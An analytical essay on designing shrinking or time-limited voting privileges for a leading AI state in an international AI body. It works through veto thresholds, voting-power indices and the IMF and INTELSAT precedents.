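# Declining or time-limited voting privileges for a leading AI state

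## Why an AI leader's votes might be made to shrink

The UN General Assembly gives every member one vote. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives more votes to members with larger economies, and the UN Security Council lets each of its five permanent members block a resolution alone. A declining or time-limited voting privilege gives one member extra votes or a veto at the start, then takes away some or all of that power on a set date, when some measured quantity changes, or after a review.

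Suppose one state's developers have by far the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. This leading AI state ("the leader") might join an international AI body only if it kept control while it was ahead, and other states might join only with some assurance that its control would end. Voting privileges that shrink over time are an attempt to get both the leader and the other states to join.

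### What each side fears

The leading AI state can carry on alone, so it has a good outside option, meaning what a state can expect if it stays out of an agreement or leaves it. This lets it ask for a lot. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal note from the research group Forethought on eighteen such bodies, gives two historical warnings that agreements can fail to include powerful states that don't get the votes they want. The International Trade Organization never came into being after the Second World War because its votes did not favour the Western powers. The United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted votes, which give some members more votes than others. These episodes illustrate the worry more than they prove it, because both had other causes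 too, and the note took about twenty hours to write and relies on conversations with language models.

Powerful states have also joined bodies with equal votes, usually where losing a vote did them little harm. They made sure UN General Assembly resolutions were not binding. They accepted equal votes in GATT, the post-war trade agreement, because it was mostly a forum for negotiation and members could easily leave. A body that could stop a company from training a model would have neither safeguard, so the question of voting privileges is likely to come up there.

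Weaker states have the opposite worry, that weighted votes make it easier for a strong member to exploit the others. Forethought also lists lower compliance among the costs of weighted voting. Developing countries campaigned against it in the 1960s and 1970s and still complain that they have too little say at the IMF and the World Bank. With AI the stakes may be larger. In November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", caused by AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Two months earlier the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that concentration of power was one of three major threats from frontier AI, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*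 (2026).

Rival states already accept unequal votes in ITER, the project to build an experimental fusion reactor. Europe casts about 45.6% of the votes there, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States about 9.1% each. But ITER's members must agree unanimously on the budget, new members, amendments and much else, which removes most of the advantage of Europe's larger share. Forethought's author also allows that states may tolerate weighted votes only in lending institutions, or only where members pay in large sums.

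A shrinking voting privilege divides control over time. The leader keeps control in the years when an adverse vote would harm it most, and the others get a written commitment that the privilege will end. This works only if the leader cares more about the near future than about later years, and if the others are willing to wait and believe the promise. The promise faces a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and a reason to break its word. If the leader's advantage in AI grows during the privileged years, it will be stronger when it has to give up the privilege than it was when it signed the agreement.

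Versions of the bargain have already been proposed. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, has backed a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) contains a plan for a US-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Other countries would have real influence over only a small number of decisions. A companion note in the series recommends "explicitly interim governance arrangements", because the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

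### Who leads, and who governs, in late 2026

The United States leads in AI today. Its companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable models, and it has most of the hardware. According to the UN's scientific panel on AI, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15% (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

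No international body has authority over the development of frontier models, the most advanced ones. The UN has two young AI bodies, the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their job as assessing evidence and building shared agreement. The panel's co-chairs declined even to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

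China has gone further in building an institution. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its stated aims are cooperation and global governance. By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, EconoTimes reported in *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organization is not yet fully operational, and its announced focus is practical partnership and capacity building in the Global South, not control of AI training runs.

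Demand for stronger oversight of AI is growing. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. On 23 November Guterres urged states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

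The United States, the leading AI state, opposes global regulation of AI for now. President Trump said so to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two governments agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and in November that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement needs voting rules, but a body that could overrule the United States would, and the United States would have to want something from such a body before accepting it.

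### The vocabulary

A few terms recur in any discussion of such rules. The figures for existing organisations in the table come from Forethought's overview.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | The percentage of all votes in an organisation that one member casts | Europe's share in ITER is about 45.6% |
| Decision threshold | The percentage of votes a proposal needs to pass | Amendments to the IMF's founding agreement need 85% |
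| Veto | The ability of one member to stop a decision alone | France can stop a Security Council resolution |
| Dilution | A fall in one member's vote share because others join, contribute more or receive more votes | A member with 60 of 100 votes drops from 60% to 50% when newcomers receive 20 new votes |
| Sunset clause | A provision that ends a right or rule on a stated date or event unless members renew it | A leader's veto lapses after ten years unless the members extend it |
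| Review clause | A duty to reconsider the rules at set intervals, without a duty to change them | The IMF must review its members' financial shares at least every five years, and may leave them alone |
| Default rule | What applies if the members fail to agree on new terms when a period ends | After a failed IMF review, the old shares stay |

A veto can come from a rule that names its holder, as in the Security Council, or from a member's share of the votes. The United States can block IMF decisions that need 85% of the votes because it is the only member with more than 15%, though no article of the IMF's agreement gives it a veto. It does not have enough votes to block decisions that need 70% on its own.

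Here "quota" means only the financial share that the IMF assigns to a member, which determines most of that member's votes. Voting theorists use the same word for the decision threshold.

### Three ways to shrink a privilege

A treaty can end or reduce the leader's privilege on a fixed date. The main appeal for the other members is that this happens automatically, so whoever wants to keep the privilege has to act. To stop the decline lawfully, the leader needs enough votes to renew the privilege or amend the treaty. If its own votes reach that threshold, the date does little to constrain it. A careful drafter would bar the leader from voting on its own extension, or set the threshold high enough that a modest group of other members could block it. The leader could still withdraw from the treaty or threaten to.

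The effect of an expiry date depends on whether it applies to the voting privilege or the whole agreement. If only the privilege expires, the body continues with equal, or at least more equal, votes. If the whole agreement expires, the members have to negotiate a new one with a leader that can still choose to proceed without them.

The weakness of a fixed end date is that drafters must choose it without knowing who will lead in AI by then, or by how much. In July 2026 the UN panel reported that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, according to Tanner and colleagues. If that pace held, a ten-year privilege would span between 17 and 30 doublings.

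An AI leader's votes could depend on a measured quantity. In INTELSAT, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, votes tracked members' use of international communications. For AI, the quantity might be a state's share of computing power, or the capability gap, which is how far the leader's systems are ahead of the next state's, often expressed in months. Someone must collect and apply the figures, and the leader's developers would probably have to open their data centres or models to outsiders. The leader could therefore stall by withholding data, disputing the method or arguing over definitions.

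The leading state can also keep its votes without cheating, by staying ahead. If a body allocated votes in proportion to the supercomputer figures above, the United States would hold about 75% of them and could pass anything with a two-thirds threshold by itself. Other states could wait a long time for that share to fall.

A formula can also exist without changing any votes. The IMF's quota formula combines the size of a member's economy with its openness, the variability of its international flows and its reserves. The result does not take effect automatically, because changing quotas requires 85% of the votes, and Forethought notes that this requirement is currently blocking changes. For a measured decline to be automatic, the treaty has to provide that votes change with the figures, without another ballot.

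One way to shrink the leader's votes is by review, in which the members promise to meet at intervals and reconsider them. This is the easiest version to sign, but it is also the easiest to obstruct, because governments must negotiate new terms, pass them by the required threshold and, if the treaty itself changes, usually get them through their legislatures. Any member or group with enough votes can block the change, and that normally includes the leader whose privilege is under review.

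The default rule therefore matters a great deal. If the old terms continue after a failed review, the leader can keep its privilege just by waiting. If the privilege lapses instead, the leader must win agreement to keep it, and the review is in practice a sunset clause with a chance to negotiate renewal.

Drafters can combine these devices. For example, a veto might end after ten years or when the capability gap falls below six months. Much of the bargain would then depend on whether the veto ends at the earlier of these two points, which favours the other members, or the later, which favours the leader.

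### What could shrink

The leader's vote share is the obvious privilege to shrink, since it can fall gradually. A named veto is harder to reduce in steps, but it can be weakened to a power of delay, similar to the one in INTELSAT's early rules, which let European members delay certain decisions for only 60 days.

The privilege can also shrink by covering fewer decisions. A leader might begin with a veto over all substantive decisions and end with a veto over amendments alone. Forethought's AGI plan starts by giving non-US members real influence over a short list of matters. That list could grow over time, which would narrow the US privilege without changing any vote shares.

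The manager hires the staff, places the contracts and runs the computers, and so knows things that the voting members do not. In INTELSAT's first years the manager was Comsat, an American company. Under Forethought's plan the United States would "call the shots day to day". A schedule that cut the leader's votes but left it in charge of operations might change less than the other members expected.

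### What the body might decide

How much any of this is worth depends on the body's powers, and the proposals differ widely.

Limits on training would constrain the leading state most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of states in capping the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research. States voting on where to set such a cap would also be deciding whether the leader may keep its lead.

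*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) sets out national rules under which developers would have to get approval in advance, report on data-centre use and pass "release gates". An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would harmonise and monitor those rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included evaluation and verification among the areas for cooperation he proposed to the Security Council in September, according to Xinhua. Inspectors would necessarily focus on the leading state because it would have the most to inspect, so that state would care a good deal about who appoints them and who sees their reports.

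The body might also distribute benefits, such as revenue or access to the systems. Forethought's AGI plan includes broad benefit sharing, even for countries that do not join. States protect such decisions with strict voting rules. The International Seabed Authority's council must be unanimous to distribute benefits, and Forethought observes that the strictest voting rules usually concern money, security or amendments.

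These privileges need not all follow the same schedule. The leader could probably give up a veto over benefit sharing early without losing much, and would hold on longest to its veto over training limits. Its rivals would want the veto over training limits to end first, because it is the one that could make the lead permanent if it lasted.

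## When a smaller vote share means less power

A treaty could cut the leading state's vote share every year for eight years without weakening its veto. Under a different decision threshold, the same cuts could end the veto in the third year. Drafters could easily overlook the threshold if they concentrate on the votes.

### The veto formula

Suppose a proposal needs at least a fraction q of all the votes, and one member holds a fraction s. If that member votes no and everyone else votes yes, the proposal gets 1 − s. It fails when 1 − s is smaller than q, so the member can block it alone when

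s > 1 − q.

A member can veto a decision with more than a third of the votes if the threshold is two-thirds, and with anything over 15% if the threshold is 85%.

Suppose the leader starts with 40% of the votes and loses three percentage points a year. Its veto ends after about 2.2 years under a two-thirds threshold, when its share reaches 33.3%, and after about 8.3 years under an 85% threshold, when its share reaches 15%. If the votes change only on each anniversary of the treaty, the veto ends on the third or ninth anniversary. Under simple majority voting, the leader would have no veto even on the first day.

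By the eighth anniversary, the leader's vote share has fallen from 40% to 16%. If decisions require 85% of the vote, it can still block everything it could block at the start.

The US share of IMF votes fell from about 33% in 1946 (Leech, *Power Relations in the International Monetary Fund*, 1998) to 16.49% by 2025 (Petróczy, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, 2025). The United States can still veto the most important decisions, but only because the threshold for some of them rose as its share fell. In *IMF Reforms* (2015), the Congressional Research Service told American legislators that one package of reforms would slightly reduce the US share and leave the veto in place.

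The formula also applies to groups. Any set of members that together hold more than 1 − q of the votes can block a proposal, so a high threshold that protects the leader's veto also makes it easier for the leader's opponents to block proposals. They need more than a third of the votes under a two-thirds threshold, but just over 15% under an 85% threshold.

### How often a vote decides the outcome

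Voting theorists measure a member's influence short of a veto by counting how often its vote decides the result. The most common measure is the Banzhaf index, which John Banzhaf published in 1965.

Calculating the normalized Banzhaf index starts with listing every combination of members that has enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is critical in a combination if the proposal would fail without its vote. Each member's score is the number of combinations in which it is critical, divided by the sum of these counts for all members, so the scores add up to 100%.

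For example, a body might have four members and a two-thirds threshold. The leader has 40% of the votes, and B, C and D have 25%, 20% and 15%. A proposal passes if the leader and at least two others support it, which makes four winning combinations. The leader is critical in all of them. B is critical in the two where it joins the leader and only one other member. When all four vote yes, the proposal would pass without B. The same is true of C and D. The counts are therefore 4, 2, 2 and 2, so the leader's index is 40% and the others have 20% each.

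Each year the leader then loses three points, and B, C and D gain one point each. After two years the leader has 34%. The others' combined 66% is just too little to pass anything without the leader, so the index has not changed. A year later the leader has 31% and the others have 69%. Now any three members can pass a proposal. Each member is critical in three combinations, so every index is 25%, and the leader has no more power than D, which has 18% of the votes.

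| Years since the start | Leader's vote share | Shares of B, C and D | Leader's index, two-thirds threshold | Leader's index, 85% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 25%, 20%, 15% | 40% | 33% |
| 2 | 34% | 27%, 22%, 17% | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | 31% | 28%, 23%, 18% | 25% | 25% |
| 8 | 16% | 33%, 28%, 23% | 25% | 25% |
| 9 | 13% | 34%, 29%, 24% | 20% | 0% |

Under the two-thirds threshold, the leader's share falls by almost half between the third year and the eighth, but the leader's power stays the same. In the ninth year, B's share of the votes passes one third and B gains a veto of its own, which the drafters may not have intended.

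Under the 85% threshold, a member whose vote share falls can lose all its power suddenly. From the first anniversary to the eighth, every member has more than 15% and therefore a veto. In the ninth year the leader drops to 13%. The other three can now pass anything without it, and no three members that include the leader reach 85%, so its votes can no longer affect any outcome. D was in the same position at the start, when it had exactly 15%.

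Before 1973, Luxembourg had a vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community that could never change a result, as Leech notes in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund* (2002). In a body with 150 members, power would fall in much smaller steps as a state's vote share declined, but the loss of a veto would still be sudden.

### Blocking and initiating

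The sociologist James Coleman argued in 1971 that a single index of voting power obscures the difference between the ability to stop a decision and the ability to get one passed, so he measured them separately. A member's power to prevent action is the fraction of winning combinations of members that would fail if it left. Its power to initiate action is the fraction of losing combinations that would win if it joined. Coleman also measured the whole body's power to act, which is the fraction of all possible combinations that win.

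The four-member body has 16 possible combinations of yes votes, including the one in which nobody votes yes. At the start, under the two-thirds threshold, four combinations win and twelve lose. The leader is critical in all four winning combinations, so its power to prevent action is 4/4, or 100%, and its power to initiate action is 4/12, or 33%. After three years of dilution, five combinations win, eleven lose, and the leader is critical in three. Its power to prevent action has fallen to 3/5, or 60%, while its power to initiate action has fallen only to 3/11, or 27%.

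Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. At 85%, proposals need a unanimous vote to pass after the first year. The leader can then block any proposal, but its power to initiate is 1/15, or about 7%.

When the United States and Britain were planning the IMF in 1943, the Americans wanted a four-fifths majority for major decisions so that they could block such decisions alone. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side, objected that the rule would limit American power to bring about changes as much as it would increase American power to stop them.

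Leech tested Keynes's argument on the votes of the IMF's 178 members in 1999, when the United States had 17.55%. The table gives his results for the Board of Governors, in which every member has a seat.

| Threshold | US Banzhaf index | US power to prevent action | US power to initiate action | Power of the board to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.4% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 50% |
| 60% | 15.9% | 98.3% | 27.6% | 21.9% |
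| 70% | 8.2% | over 99.9% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 85% | 3.6% | 100% | about 0.001% | about 0.001% |

Under simple majority voting in the IMF, the United States has a considerably larger share of the power than of the votes. When decisions require an 85% majority, its power index is almost the same as that of Japan, which had 6.3% of the votes. Leech concluded that the American insistence on a veto was counterproductive and that the IMF should take all its decisions by simple majority.

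I think a leader would say, with some reason, that this goes too far. A state that mainly wants to prevent certain things can do so under the 85% rule.

 The conclusion suits a state that wants new decisions at least as much as it fears them.

The figures also rest on the strong assumption, built into the Banzhaf and Coleman measures, that every combination of yes votes is equally likely, as if each government tossed a coin. With 178 governments voting this way, the yes side would rarely end up far from half of the votes, and the chance of reaching 85% would be one in 80,000. In practice IMF members have reached it repeatedly, because governments negotiate before they vote and often want the same thing. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis attacked power indices for leaving out what voters want. Leech replies that the indices are tools for designing institutions and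 do not predict behaviour. He accepts that the IMF rarely holds formal votes, but argues that everyone bargains with the vote shares in mind.

The choice of index also matters a great deal at high thresholds. In his 1998 paper, Leech also calculated the Shapley–Shubik index, which accounts for the order in which members might join a coalition. For 85% decisions in 1996, the United States had 17.8% of the votes, but 3.1% of the power by the Banzhaf index and 19.1% by the Shapley–Shubik index. It would be unwise to rely on just one of these power figures to tell a leader that an 85% threshold makes it as weak as a middling member. The veto formula doesn't depend on either index.

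In an AI body, the value of being able to block a vote depends on what happens when a vote fails. If members must vote to impose a limit on training, a failed vote leaves the leader free to continue, so a high threshold protects it. But if developers need the body's permission before a large training run, a failed vote stops the run. The same 85% threshold would then let any group with more than 15% of the votes block the leader's large training runs, and the leader would probably want a much lower threshold.

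### Losing votes and gaining power

A member's power can rise when its vote share falls. Suppose the leader and its main rival have 45% of the votes each, two small members have 5% each, and a proposal needs more than half. The leader and one small member together have exactly 50%, which is not enough. The Banzhaf index gives the leader and the rival 33.3% of the power each, and the small members 16.7% each.

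The two large states then agree to give up votes. The leader's share falls to 42% and the rival's to 40%, while each small member's share rises to 9%. The leader can now win with any one partner, since 42% and 9% make 51%, but the rival and one small member together have only 49%. The leader's index rises to 50% and the rival's falls to 16.7%. The small members gain no power, although they have nearly twice as many votes as before.

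Theorists call this the paradox of redistribution. According to Petróczy, Dietrich Fischer and Andrew Schotter proved in 1978 that it can occur in any weighted voting system with at least seven members, as measured by either of the two popular power indices. Under simple majority voting, four members are enough. The proof does not show that the paradox is common or large.

In practice, however, voting weight and power sometimes move in opposite directions. Dreyer and Schotter found in 1980, according to Petróczy, that proposed changes to the IMF's rules would reduce the voting weight of 38 countries but increase their power as measured by the Banzhaf index. The changes included higher voting thresholds, which tend to even out the index and so help small members. Leech also found cases in the IMF's annual records, though he describes the effects as small. In 1947, for example, Britain's vote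 share rose but its power fell on both indices.

As a privilege declines, the leader's falling vote share is poor evidence of falling power if most of the reallocated votes come from its closest rival or go to states that usually side with the leader.

### How the IMF's threshold rose from 80% to 85%

The highest special majority in the IMF's original rules was 80%. The first amendment to those rules, which took effect in July 1969, introduced the 85% majority. It also created special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the IMF allocates to its members.

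Leech writes that the change let the United States keep its veto while contributing a smaller share of the money. Joseph Gold, the IMF's general counsel at the time, gave a different reason in *Legal Technique in the Creation of a New International Reserve Asset* (Gold, 1969). The countries of the European Common Market had about 16% of the votes and wanted about as much influence over the new asset as the United States, which had about 22%. An 85% threshold let them block decisions if they voted together. Gold's account fits the numbers better, since the United States, with 22%, already had a veto at an 80% threshold.

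The American veto was the issue a few years later. *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund* (Gold, 1976) describes a review of quotas that doubled the combined share of the major oil exporters, so the industrial countries had to give up votes. The United States agreed to reduce its share of the votes from 20.75% to 19.96%, on the understanding that amendments to the IMF's founding agreement, and other decisions that needed an 80% majority, would in future need 85%.

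At the old threshold, 19.96% would have been just too little for a veto. Gold adds that new members could have diluted the American share further below what he called "the Plimsoll line", after the mark on a ship's hull that shows how heavily it may be loaded. The United States gave up less than one point of its vote share in the deal, but the higher threshold made its veto much safer by raising its margin above the veto line from 0.75 points to 4.96.

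It could ask for this because it still had a veto over both parts of the deal. The change in quotas already needed 85% of the votes, and the amendment needed 80%. The amendment, which the IMF's governors approved in April 1976, also greatly increased the number of decisions that required a special majority.

The higher threshold of 85% still preserves the US veto. It applies to quota changes, amendments, gold sales and allocations of special drawing rights, according to the IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016). With 16.49% of the votes, the United States could not block any of these decisions alone if the threshold were 80%. But its margin is thin again. Reusing the formula from the 2010 quota reform would reportedly cut its share by about 2.5 percentage points, ending its veto, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*.

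American law provides for a similar change at the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. The U.S. Code's *Authority to Agree to Amendments to Articles of Agreement* authorises the American governor of the IFC to agree to raise the majority required for capital increases from 75% to 80%, and for amendments from 80% to 85%. The share of votes a member needs to block a capital increase would then fall from just over 25% to just over 20%, and the share needed to block an amendment from just over 20% to just over 15%. Congress did not state its reasons in the provision, which is therefore weaker evidence of motive than Gold's account of the IMF.

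### What to fix besides the share

Rivals who accept a declining vote share for the leader would want the treaty to set the voting threshold for each kind of decision and make it hard to raise. An ordinary amendment rule would not be enough while the leader can still veto amendments, because the leader could demand a higher threshold in exchange for agreeing to some other change, as the United States did in 1976. The treaty could instead rule out increases until the scheduled decline is complete. It could also bar any member from blocking a decision alone from a certain date, whatever its vote share.

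Drafters could choose the threshold so that power roughly follows votes. Petróczy looked for such a threshold at the IMF by calculating the Banzhaf index of all 191 members at every level from 50% to 87% and comparing it with their vote shares. The total mismatch was smallest at about 58%, where the United States would have 16.9% of the power with 16.5% of the votes. It would have 23.3% of the power at 50% and 2.9% at 85%. The worst relative mismatch for any single member was smallest at 60%. The drawback of a higher threshold is that fewer proposals pass. At 58%, about 26% of all possible combinations of members win, roughly half as many as under a simple majority.

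Those percentages apply only to the IMF's current distribution of votes. In the four-member body, a two-thirds threshold matches the leader's power to its votes at the start, but after eight years the leader has 25% of the power with 16% of the votes. If the shares change every year, the best threshold will change too, and adjusting it each time would give the members something else to disagree about.

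The treaty also has to specify which votes count towards the threshold. Ordinary decisions at the IMF need a majority of the votes cast, so abstentions don't count. Special majorities are percentages of all the votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. Suppose the leader's share has fallen to 30% and the threshold is two-thirds of the votes cast. If members with 15% of the votes abstain, the leader has 30 of the remaining 85, or 35%, and can again block a decision on its own.

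States can also block a decision when it requires the support of a minimum number of states. Amendments at the IMF also need the support of three-fifths of the members, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. A large group of small states can therefore block an amendment even if together they hold few votes.

No schedule can fully control who votes with whom. Leech calculated what would have happened in 1996 if the fifteen countries of the European Union had voted as a single member with 28.8% of the IMF's votes. The United States would have kept all its votes, but its power over ordinary decisions would have dropped from 27% to 6% on the Banzhaf index, though only from 21% to 16% on the Shapley–Shubik index. Alliances can also work in the leader's favour. Once its share has fallen to 13%, it can still block any decision that requires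 85% of the votes if it has one dependable ally with a little over 2%.

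## INTELSAT: votes that followed use of the satellites

INTELSAT, which owned satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents, is probably the closest precedent for a leading state whose votes shrank under rules it had accepted. The United States cast 61% of the votes when INTELSAT began in 1964, but its share was 19% by 1996. The 1964 agreement let the American share fall a little but kept it above half. The agreement that replaced it in 1973 tied each member's votes to its use of the satellites.

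### Why the United States shared its lead

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. It had the technology and the money to build a global system alone, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Comsat, the company Congress created in 1962 to set up the system, raised $200 million from investors, who wanted more shares than it had to sell. It ordered the first satellite before any other country had signed an agreement. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that their technology was not good enough and settled for the best deal they could get.

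The American government had nevertheless committed itself to a shared system before it consulted any partner. Two days after Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race, and the plan he accepted consisted of a Moon landing and a global satellite system. Officials wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and a system imposed by the United States would have made poor propaganda. They also expected the telephone company AT&T to build a monopoly serving only rich countries if the government did nothing.

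The United States also had a practical reason to seek other governments' consent. A satellite link needs an earth station at each end, so those governments had to build stations or let Americans build them. For their money, INTELSAT's members got satellite service, a return on their investment, free use of the inventions from the work, and some say in running the system.

The United States wanted an agreement quickly and preferred to start with a small group of countries. According to Forethought, it promised to renegotiate later in return for this speed. The first terms would be interim and favour the United States, and Washington expected the "definitive" terms that followed to be worse for it. The Europeans accepted a weak position for a few years in exchange for a second negotiation, when they might have more to bargain with.

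### The votes of 1964

The interim agreement opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964. The British printing is Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Under Article V, each member had as many votes as its quota, the percentage of the system's cost that it paid.

As the U.S. government later explained, the negotiators based the quotas on expected use, relying mainly on estimates of long-distance telephone traffic in 1968. Experts had drawn up these estimates in Rome in 1963 and refined them in Montreal the following spring. According to Forethought, the estimates included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

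Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1%, but the treaty's annex gives 61.0%. The annex is right, because its nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100 with that figure. A share of 60.1% would also have been too small to guarantee the United States a majority. Forethought's figure looks like an accidental swap of two digits.

That guarantee came from Article XII. New members' quotas came out of everyone else's in proportion, but the newcomers' original quotas could not add up to more than 17%. The founders therefore kept at least 83% of what they started with, and the American floor was

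61.0 × 0.83 = 50.63.

Starting from 60.1%, the result would have been 49.88%. The table shows the effect of the full 17% dilution on all the founders.

| Members | Votes in August 1964 | Votes after the full dilution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Britain | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| France | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Twelve other European founders | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
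| New members | 0 | 17.0 |

These figures apply if all the newcomers join at once. If they join in stages, later newcomers dilute earlier ones as well as the founders, and the American share stays slightly higher. Two groups with 8.5% each would leave the American share at 51.07%.

Ordinary decisions, such as approving a particular earth station, needed a majority of the votes cast. The United States could make these decisions alone if the meeting had a quorum, which required other members with at least 8.5 votes to be present. For fourteen kinds of major decision, the members in favour needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. These included decisions on the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges to users and Comsat's pay.

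With the United States at 61 votes, a major decision needed 73.5, and the other members together had 39. If the leader has s votes, the others have 100 − s, so they can reach the required s + 12.5 without it only if s is 43.75 or less. The United States could not fall below 50.63 votes, so it had a veto over every major decision for as long as the interim agreement lasted.

The United States could not carry a major decision alone, however. It needed 12.5 votes beyond its own, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so it also needed at least one European partner. The Europeans could use this to hold out for changes, but on some matters only for 60 days. If the members had not agreed by then on the satellites for the first global network, or on certain budgets, contracts and launches for the early phases, the extra votes required fell to 8.5, exactly the number that Canada,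 Australia and Japan held.

As new members joined and diluted the founders' votes, the three non-European founders together fell below 8.5 votes, so the United States needed a little more support from others even after the 60 days. But the 12.5 votes became easier to collect, because the requirement stayed the same while the other members' total votes grew. At the start, the United States needed the support of members holding 32% of the votes outside its own share, but after full dilution it would need only 25%.

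Comsat further increased American influence because it both cast the American vote and managed INTELSAT. As manager, it drew up the budgets, recommended the satellites and placed the contracts, though the committee of members had to approve any contract worth more than $500,000. Comsat was a private company with shareholders, and the president appointed only three of its fifteen directors.

Forethought notes that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. This may mean that the voting rules seldom mattered, or that members gave way because they knew how a vote would go.

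### An interim agreement with no end date

Article IX set a timetable for replacing the interim terms. The committee had to report on permanent terms by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of receiving the report. The report had to represent "all shades of opinion", so the American majority could not leave out proposals it disliked. The governments would then "seek to ensure" that the permanent terms were in force by 1 January 1970.

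That was a target, and missing it carried no penalty. Under Article XV, the interim agreement stayed in force until the definitive one replaced it. Delay therefore favoured the United States, which kept its majority, its veto and its company as manager in the meantime. Under Article IX, the committee was even to consider whether to keep the interim arrangements permanently.

The other members had few ways to punish delay. Any of them could withdraw on three months' notice, but a member that left still owed its share of existing commitments. The rules also divided its quota among the remaining members, so a walkout in protest would have raised the American vote share.

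An agreement that expired in 1970 would have been risky for everyone, because the members owned working satellites together and needed some body to run them. The drafters could have let only the special voting rules lapse, with simpler ones applying until the members agreed on something better, but they did not.

### What the United States offered, and what it got

American position papers show that the United States at first meant to give up only some of its privilege. In October 1967 the U.S. government proposed recalculating each member's investment share every year from its actual use of the satellites and setting its votes to match. No member would cast more than 50% of the votes, and every substantive decision would need two-thirds of them, but Comsat would remain the manager.

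The 50% limit was a smaller concession than it looked, because with a two-thirds threshold the United States would have kept its veto until its share fell to a third. The veto would also have protected Comsat's position as manager. Replacing Comsat required a recommendation from the governing body and then the consent of an assembly of members, and members with two-thirds of the votes or investment had to agree at each stage. The United States would still have given up some power. It would have needed 16.7 votes from other members to carry a major decision, up from 12.5, and could no longer have settled ordinary matters of substance alone.

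A draft treaty of February 1969 repeated most of this. Its notes grade the committee's support for various ideas on a six-step scale, from "unanimous" down to "proposal". A "substantial majority" backed votes in proportion to investment. The clause naming Comsat as manager received only the two lowest grades. An American position paper written the same week still called for Comsat to remain manager "for the foreseeable future".

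The American side was divided over whether INTELSAT should have legal personality, meaning the right to own property and sign contracts in its own name. Many members wanted this, and it would make INTELSAT easier to run without Comsat. Comsat, which had more to lose than the State Department, advised against the change. It warned of tax costs of about $5 million a year and observed that some foreign partners saw the change as a way to reduce its influence. The State Department thought the tax problem could be solved and called the Europeans' argument "not unfounded". INTELSAT eventually got legal personality.

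The conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969, roughly on schedule, and adjourned in March with too many competing proposals to settle. A preparatory committee met three times that year to narrow them down. By the time the second conference began in February 1970, the target date had passed. Japan and Australia then offered a compromise, and a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft. The final conference started in April 1971 and agreed the text in May.

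Under Article XX, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) could take effect only once two-thirds of the old members had approved it, including members with at least two-thirds of the old quotas. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so it could have stopped the agreement by not ratifying it. The article also barred the agreement from taking effect more than eighteen months after it opened for signature on 20 August 1971. It took effect on 12 February 1973, eight days before that limit and more than three years after the original target. If the members had missed the limit, the interim terms would have continued, with no new date for replacing them.

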